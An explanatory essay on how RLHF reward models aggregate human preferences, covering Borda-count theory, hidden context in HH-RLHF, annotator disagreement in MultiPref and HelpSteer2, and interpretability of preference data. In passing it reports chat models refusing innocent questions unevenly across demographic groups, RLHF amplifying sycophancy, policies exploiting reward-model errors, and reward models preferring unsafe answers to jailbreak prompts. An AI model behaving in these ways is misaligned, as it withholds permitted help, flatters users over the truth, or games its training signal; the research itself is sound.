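Suppose half of the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. If answer a is more helpful and answer b is less harmful, p(a, b) is 0.5, the same value it would have if every rater had chosen at random.

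### Training as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked lower. The equivalent for answers is the average rate at which an answer beats the others in the pool:

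Borda(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all answers b

The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. It also assumes that the model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best set of scores exists.

The proof is short. Let r(a) be the score of answer a and σ the Bradley–Terry probability. At the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. Leaving out the penalty, this gives

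sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b)

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's total wins, even if they get individual pairs wrong. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over every answer b in the pool. Each term rises with t, so f does too. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win, f(r(a)) equals a's total wins. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

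The equation is much older than reward models. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Their survey covers recent work that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to training on human feedback.

### An extra answer changes the winner

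Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developer collects comparisons of A and B only, A wins 60 to 40. With C in the pool, the win rates are as follows:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. C cannot win, because every annotator prefers B to C. But C changes the result because B wins every comparison with it, while 40% of annotators prefer C to A.

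Solving the equations from the proof gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but annotators choose A over B 60% of the time. Swapping the scores of A and B would match more individual choices (73% instead of 67%), but it would increase the loss.

The result also depends on how often C turns up. Let q be C's share of the answers drawn for comparison, with A and B splitting the rest equally. B's Borda count minus A's is then

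0.5q − 0.1

so B leads once C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. In chatbot training a language model usually writes the candidate answers, and q is simply how often it happens to produce something like C. A developer who switches to a different model for writing candidates could change the best answer without asking annotators anything new.

Paraphrases have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many versions of a few underlying answers, and that the number of versions can affect the result of Bradley–Terry training. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours. This removes the dependence on duplicates, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness, which is another choice that the annotators' judgments don't determine.

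People can also exploit the pool deliberately. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that strategically choosing which AI models to enter in a ranking based on human preferences can raise a model's rank under Borda scoring.

### Borda count and average utility

A natural goal for a pooled reward is average utility, the value of an answer averaged over all the hidden contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average utility if the hidden context shifts each answer's value by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution for every answer. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Careless mistakes by raters might roughly fit this. Switching between judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness doesn't, because it hardly affects the choice between two soup recipes but can reverse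 the choice between a lock-picking guide and a refusal.

When the condition fails, the two orders can differ greatly. The Borda count effectively converts each answer's value in each context to a percentile among the available answers, then averages the percentiles across contexts. A strong preference for an answer therefore raises its average little more than a mild one if both put the answer near the top.

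In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave a model options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number, while options from 0.8 up were worth either double their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Every option's average value was its number, but the learned scores followed the Borda count. Under that count, option 0.9 ties with option 0.4, because in half of the contexts 0.9 loses to everything below 0.8.

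Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine an assistant for college applicants, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few depend on it. Mentioning the grant gives higher average utility, while leaving it out gets a higher Borda count. But maximising average utility risks giving a small group with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

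Comparisons alone cannot always recover average utility. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their comparison data would be identical however much was collected, and any training method that relies only on comparisons must rank the answers wrongly for at least one of them.

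Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator, but not one, are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. The time an annotator takes to choose may also carry some information about how strongly they feel.

### Reward models trained on one standard or both

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to test the effect of pooling, but they had to alter the dataset first. Most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests and most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke the chatbot, so a model trained on both could easily infer which standard applied, even though the input didn't state it.

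To hide it, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the other standard. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time. They say this is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one unsafe answer. They also measured how often each model picked the answer people had preferred in HH-RLHF's helpfulness test data.

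| Training labels | Preferred the unsafe answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy but preferred the unsafe answer to 47 of the 187 prompts (25.1%), compared with 7 (3.7%) for the harmlessness model. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that combining competing objectives in one reward model is one cause of jailbreaks. The experiment supports this for their relabelled data, but it is weaker evidence for the Borda theorem, because almost any compromise between the two standards would produce a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

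The relabelling also limits what the experiment can show about HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one standard did much worse than chance on the other, but models trained on a mixture did well on both. Larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The prompts probably explain part of this success, since a model that can recognise the type of request from the prompt doesn't need to compromise between the two standards.

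Relying on the prompt also has risks. Chehbouni and colleagues found almost no overlap in topic between the two parts of the dataset. They also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, while "old" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part. A model could learn to treat words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" as signs of a hostile request. Chat models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the dataset showed exaggerated safety behaviour, such as refusing innocent questions, to different degrees for different demographic groups.

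Jailbreaks might exploit the same weakness by making a harmful request look like an ordinary one, so that the model applies the wrong standard. The experiment couldn't test this explanation, because the relabelling removed the link between prompt and standard.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer, to reflect how its value varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the score as normally distributed. The chance that answer a beats answer b is then

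Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of ten fixed score levels. Both versions learn from the same chosen-or-rejected labels as an ordinary reward model. An answer gets a wide range if it beats strong rivals and loses to weak ones more often than its average score would suggest.

The ranges make it possible to estimate how much hidden context matters in a dataset. The measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, as opposed to the spread within each answer's range:

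r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

The version with a mean and standard deviation had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both combined. The version with ten levels had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. As expected, r² fell in both versions when the researchers pooled the labels. But the first version had an r² of 0.53 on the pooled labels, and the second had the same value on the harmlessness labels alone, so a single r² can't show whether a dataset mixes two standards.

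A developer can also use the ranges to make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its range instead of its average. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The unsafe answer has the higher average, but the refusal ranks higher by the 1st percentile, at −0.20 compared with −1.33.

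| Model trained on combined labels | Preferred the unsafe answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by low point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, judged by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, judged by low point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit comes from the caution, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their averages. The best result nearly halves the ordinary model's failure rate and lowers helpfulness accuracy by two points, but the failure rate is still well above the 3.7% of the model trained only on harmlessness.

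Scoring an answer by the low point of its estimated value penalises any answer whose value seems to vary, whatever the reason. This works well for jailbreaks because the dispute is about safety. On a political or religious question, the same rule could favour an evasive answer just because raters disagree about the other answers.

### Shared preferences and dominant groups

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that under idealised conditions a pooled reward preserves raters' shared concern for safety, even if they disagree about most other things. If every rater's dislike of unsafe behaviour outweighs any other preference, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons scores every safe option above every unsafe one.

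HH-RLHF doesn't meet this condition. The workers in the helpfulness task may well have disapproved of bank robbery, but they were asked which answer was more helpful. A preference that all the raters share can be missing from the labels because the raters weren't asked to apply it.

Lin and Brown also prove that a group supplying enough of the data can dictate the entire order. In the example with A, B and C, the threshold is two-thirds under both their formula and the Borda count. If a share p of annotators rank A, B, C, then A's total is 2p and B's is 2 − p, so A moves ahead when p exceeds two-thirds. Above that threshold, the minority's preferences affect the scores but not the order.

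In simulated robot tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured safe behaviour but also over-rewarded the larger group's goals. Lin and Brown wanted to reuse the reward for new tasks, and those extra preferences interfered with this.

Even when every annotator prefers the same answer, a trained reward model can rank it below the alternative. The model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. Training finds the best overall fit, and a unanimous comparison may have too little influence on that fit. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this reversal can happen in models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extended the result to richer models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a method of reweighting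 the Bradley–Terry loss that can restore agreement with unanimous and majority preferences.

### A lower average for the usual winner

Researchers can test whether a reward model favours one kind of answer by comparing average scores, but counting annotators' choices can give the opposite result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that annotators can prefer answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the user in nearly every comparison, while the learned reward gives the agreeing answers a lower average score.

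For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 1 and the tenth scores −10. A score of 1 beats a score of 0 about 73% of the time, so annotators prefer the agreeing answer in about 66% of comparisons. Yet agreeing answers average −0.1, which is below the correcting answers' 0. The reward model's scores reproduce the annotators' choices exactly, so this gap is not a model error. It arises because a very bad answer counts as only one loss in the win rate but can lower the average score without limit.

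Shapira and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences, the difference in average scores has the same sign as the average log-odds of winning. If the formula doesn't fit, even the signs can differ.

When training moves the language model only slightly from its starting point, the model shifts towards the kind of answer with the higher average reward. The effect of stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring answers. With the numbers above, all but the lightest training would make the model agree more, despite the lower average reward for agreeing.

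The researchers also used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that did not. When the researchers repeatedly sampled answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

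### The case for Borda pooling and the case against

In the example with three answers, the Borda count chooses B, which every annotator ranks first or second. A has more first places, but 40% of annotators rank it last. B may well be the better choice for an assistant that serves everyone. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with stronger support from a narrower majority. They also note the classic complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones.

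The Borda count also produces a ranking when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single score can match all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that the chance of such a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. In this example, the Borda count gives all three answers the same score, which seems fair.

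There is also a practical argument for the Borda count. Many voting rules award points by position, such as 1 for first place, a half for second and a third for third. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is essentially the only such rule that a developer can compute from pairwise win rates. The others need each person's full ranking, which preference datasets seldom contain, as *Leaderboard Hacking* notes about its own alternative.

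However, the Borda count can fail to select an answer that beats every other answer head to head, as A does in the example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward training inherits, along with sensitivity to near-duplicates. Annotators can also get the result they want by misreporting their rankings. If the 60% who favour A pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win.

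Other rules use the same comparisons. If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins both of its contests and comes first. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of answering that does at least as well as any alternative in direct comparisons, without using a single score. It would choose A here and mix the three answers equally in the circular case. Halpern and colleagues report that, under a Bradley–Terry model of each person's choices, Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, which the Borda count doesn't.

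For HH-RLHF, a developer doesn't need to infer the hidden context, since Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. Training one reward model on each set and adding their scores with a stated weight would make the trade-off explicit. The developer would still have to choose the weight and put the two models' scores on a common scale.

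## Majority votes over annotators who disagree

Anthropic's raters disagreed partly because they were answering two different questions. People also disagree when they answer the same question about the same two responses, and the usual remedy is a majority vote. We can see what such a vote removes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, because only the merged labels were public at first and the individual judgments were released later.

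### How each dataset arrived at one label

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Four annotators, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, compared each pair. Each annotator either declared a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was clearly or only slightly better. The published target was the majority's choice.

When only a few annotators label an item, there is often no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) treats crowdworkers and experts as separate pools and finds that the two experts disagree on 50.1% of items, so any single expert label for those items depends on a tie-breaking convention.

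To build *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 US annotators through the data company Scale AI. At least three people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, along with four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and published their average. If those three still differed by more than two points, the team dropped the whole pair of answers, which removed about 10% of the samples. Together with other quality checks, this filtering excluded about half of all annotations.

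Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with the ratings 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The plain average is 0.8, but the three closest ratings average 0, which is sensible if the 4 was a slip. The rule works less well when raters split into two groups. Given 0, 0, 4, 4 and 1, it keeps 0, 0 and 1, for a target of 0.33. If the last rater had said 3 instead of 1, it would keep 3, 4 and 4, for a target of 3.67. This two-point change by one rater moves the target by more than three points but would move the plain average by 0.4. In both cases, the answer passes the final filter as one that raters agreed on.

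Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last exclusions, on a version of Cohen's kappa where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also clarified its instructions, which probably helped. But discarding the ratings furthest from the others raises agreement even if the remaining ratings are no more accurate.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

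Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 pairs that the filter had removed. For HelpSteer2, they calculated each annotator's preference from the difference between their two ratings. They call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. Kappa for the preferences was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

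To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
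| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or how to read an unclear prompt, and that most reflect individual taste, not annotator error. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, but two answers can differ in length even when the vote split because someone was tired. People also often contradict their own earlier judgments, as the comparison of ratings with direct choices showed, so researchers would need to ask the same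 annotators again to show that a disagreement reflects stable tastes.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct either on the merged labels or on each annotator's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each Bradley–Terry model assigned to the answer it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean that the model scored both answers equally in every pair.

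| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly divided | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

"Agreed preference" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "strongly divided" means that each answer had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it. The models were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. They were less decisive on ties, so they could treat some pairs as close, but they did not treat divided pairs that way. Training on every label made the MultiPref model less decisive on all kinds of pairs, by a similar amount for agreed and divided ones.

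Models trained by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings did somewhat better. With merged labels, the average gap between two predicted ratings was 0.71 points for divided pairs and 0.81 for agreed ones, but 0.83 for strongly divided pairs.

### Why one score per answer can't represent a split

A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by giving the two answers similar scores. It would do the same if every annotator thought the answers were equally good, so a small gap in scores could mean either disagreement or indifference.

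Giving similar scores to the two answers in a disputed pair can also conflict with the scores needed to match votes on other pairs. Suppose half of users always want a short answer, S, and half want a long one, L. A third answer, L+, is L with a mistake corrected, and 95% of users prefer it to L. Users who want short answers still choose S over L+, so the vote between those two is also 50–50. If S and L had equal scores, L+ would need a much higher score than L to match the 95% vote, but it would then also score much higher than S, despite the even split between S and L+.

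With unlimited votes and each pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for L+, 0 for S and −0.66 for L:

| Comparison | Actual vote | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| L+ over L | 95% | 79% |
| L+ over S | 50% | 66% |
| S over L | 50% | 66% |

The model turns two even splits into two-to-one preferences, even though it was trained on every vote. Two reward models, one for each half of the users, would fit all three votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this general approach. It trains ensembles of reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each answer in MultiPref and other datasets.

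### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues gave each answer a mean and a variance, as distributional preference learning does, but trained the model on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The model predicts a tie if the two answers' values differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a clear preference if they differ by more than 1.5.

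The extra categories distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree. Suppose the difference averages 0. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts that about 95% of annotators will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts that only 13% will call a tie, while 31% will clearly prefer one answer and 31% the other. If the labels recorded only winners, both cases would look like a 50–50 vote.

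AUROC measured how well each model ranked pairs that strongly divided annotators as more contentious than pairs on which they agreed, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on merged labels. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted a probability for each of the five possible ratings scored 0.648, while no single-score model exceeded 0.489. The mean-and-variance model chose the preferred answer about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% and 66.3% on MultiPref).

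These are still weak detectors, and the baseline needs careful interpretation. For single-score models, the researchers treated a small score gap as the sign of a dispute. By that measure, Nemotron, a larger reward model from Nvidia, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Treating a large gap as the sign would give 0.600, close to the new model's result. An ordinary reward model's scores therefore contained some of the information, but in the opposite direction from the one the test assumed.

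### AI judges that have to pick a winner

Developers often compare chatbots by asking another language model which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues ran one such judge on the same pairs, using the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

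When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. In a separate test on unclear prompts, a judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked the user to clarify 6.94.

The researchers then used their HelpSteer2 model to find the 50 most contentious prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. For six unclear prompts, one model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. In one prompt, the user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4-Turbo explained that it couldn't view images, asked the user to type out the integral, and scored 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for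 the image, produced a solution, and scored 8.

A model trained to ask or refuse whenever people disagree will therefore lose points on those prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks use only prompts on which people agree. That would remove the penalty but make the benchmark worse at detecting a model that refuses too often.

Rankings of models can hide disagreement among human judges too. *Whose Gold?* finds that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts rank the dataset's six models identically, despite their many disagreements over individual answers. It estimates that the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models.

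### The case for majority labels

Some disagreements come from mistakes, and voting corrects these well. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five annotators this rises to 84%. In HelpSteer2's published data, helpfulness ratings have a 0.94 correlation with correctness ratings, which suggests that annotators were largely judging a matter of fact.

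*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each MultiPref annotator is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. It rates a majority as reliable and a smaller group as less so. Chat models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2. But someone who consistently likes short answers may look unreliable if most other annotators like long ones.

Measuring how a population divides is also expensive, because a few votes give a poor estimate. If people are evenly split on a pair, four random annotators will still be unanimous one time in eight. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample, and measuring each split accurately would take many more.

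A developer may also need a single policy. A chatbot has to either answer or decline a question about overthrowing a government in a video game. If 60% of people would prefer an answer, that doesn't determine how the chatbot should respond to the other 40%.

### Soft labels and variance-aware rewards

A soft label keeps the share of votes each answer received. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, count a tie as half a vote for each side:

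share for A = (votes for A + ½ × ties) / (all votes, including ties)

If a tie counts as half a vote, two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a share of 0.625. One vote for A and three ties give the same share, although only the first group of annotators disagreed about the winner. The share also counts clear and slight preferences equally.

Fang and colleagues discard pairs with a share of exactly 0.5, which removes both unanimous ties and pairs on which annotators split two against two. The model is therefore never trained on the most evenly divided pairs, even though soft labels are meant to preserve disagreement.

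Soft labels still leave a Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer, and they may carry less usable information than hoped. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, models trained on vote shares beat a simple word-frequency baseline at identifying contested comments by only 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) finds that training on individual votes works better than training on vote shares when each image in a photo dataset has only a few votes, but that the two perform equally well with full vote distributions.

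Fang and colleagues mainly propose a reward model that gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, since doubling every r and s leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The researchers therefore add labels for whether an answer exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that exceeds them with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.50 must have r = 1 and s = 1. If the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.50, r is still 1 but s is 2.

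The results below are for models with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Mean and spread, soft labels | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
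| Mean and spread, with thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |

Training on majority labels worked better than training on soft labels on one benchmark but worse on the other, where it also produced much less accurate probabilities. During reinforcement learning, the reward model trained on majority labels deteriorated quickly as the chatbot learned to exploit its errors, while the Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels held up better.

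The threshold model's large gain on RewardBench is hard to attribute to how it handles disagreement, because it was the only one of the four models trained on extra labels from a stronger AI model. Those labels were made by splitting the AI's scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles and include no human votes, so the spread the threshold model learned may partly measure how hard the AI's scores are to predict. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels would help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of handling disagreement.

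### What the annotators are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right way to combine annotators' judgments depends on why a developer asks for them. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developer's own standards to more cases than the developer could review, so disagreement is mostly noise and a single label is usually enough. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained with RLHF, fits this description, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

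Under the evidence model, the developer uses annotators to find something out. If the question is factual, a majority vote is defensible for the reason given in the 70% example. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the split among annotators is the answer, so the developer should keep the vote shares.

Under the authority model, annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Majority rule is a familiar way to settle such decisions, but Coyne notes that it needs a moral argument and is easier to defend when people in the minority on one issue can be in the majority on others. Selecting representative annotators also matters much more under this model. Removing those who often disagree with the rest, as HelpSteer2's quality checks did, would undermine the basis for the annotators' authority.

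Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. HelpSteer2's annotators already rated correctness and verbosity separately, so a developer could use the majority vote on whether an answer is correct and keep the full range of opinion on how long it should be.

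## What interpretability tools recover from preference labels

Most preference datasets record which answer annotators preferred but not why. An analyst who wants the reasons has to infer them from the labelled pairs or from a reward model trained on those pairs. Interpretability tools can now do part of this automatically, and typically produce statements such as "annotators dislike refusals". Such a statement may describe what people value, but it may also reflect which answers the developers showed them, how the developers turned the annotators' responses into labels, or which language model the reward model started from.

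### From answer pairs to named preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for patterns in preference data without choosing them in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. The result captures how the two answers differ, but its individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

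A sparse autoencoder makes this difference between the two answers readable. It is a small neural network that learns to describe each input with a few features from a fixed list and to rebuild the input from that description. Movva and colleagues used a list of 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature. If a feature corresponds to emoji use, a positive value means that answer A has more emoji, a negative value means that B does, and zero means no difference.

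The features start out unnamed, so a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with its values.

Only then do the labels come in. For each feature z, the researchers fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

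where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it is common in long answers. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

Movva and colleagues call a feature a "measurable" preference if it varies between paired answers, and an "expressed" preference if it also predicts the label. If both answers to every prompt are formal, the labels can't show whether anyone likes formality.

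The features leave out part of what the labels contain. Across five datasets, they captured on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but 30% for HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's two labelling aims may partly explain its low figure. If evasive answers lose when workers want help and win when workers are looking for harm, a single β averages the two effects. Adding the prompt to a linear classifier didn't help, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a linear classifier, unlike a reward model, can't reverse a feature's effect from one prompt to another.

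One dataset, Community Alignment, includes annotators' written reasons for some of their choices. An AI judge matched at least one active feature to the stated reason about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The judge ignored direction, so praise for a list would count as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. The test therefore supports the choice of features but not the signs of their effects.

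### How the candidate answers shape the findings

Annotators for the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets received the same instruction to start conversations with a chatbot about values, yet Movva and colleagues found different kinds of features in the two. In PRISM, the chatbot's answers differed from one another mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with topics like abortion, while in Community Alignment they differed in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset.

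This is probably because PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values". An analyst who compared only the expressed preferences might conclude that PRISM's annotators cared more about tone, when Community Alignment's annotators had seen little variation in tone.

Community Alignment also produced a misleading preference. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples Movva and colleagues read, sustainability had little to do with the question. Someone who asked what to wear to a formal event got advice about renting clothes to reduce waste, and someone building a website got advice about hosts that use renewable energy. The request for diverse values probably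 led to these remarks. Annotators may have disliked only their irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### Preferences that conflict between datasets

The table gives one strong or distinctive preference from each of the five datasets, with the source of that dataset's labels. Effects are changes in win rate after controlling for length.

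| Dataset | Source of the label | Feature of the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' choices under two aims | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors' votes | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| PRISM | Top-ranked answer against bottom-ranked | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Preferred answer out of four | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
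| Reddit | Comment upvotes | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance raised it on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. Developers often mix such datasets for training, which can give a model contradictory signals.

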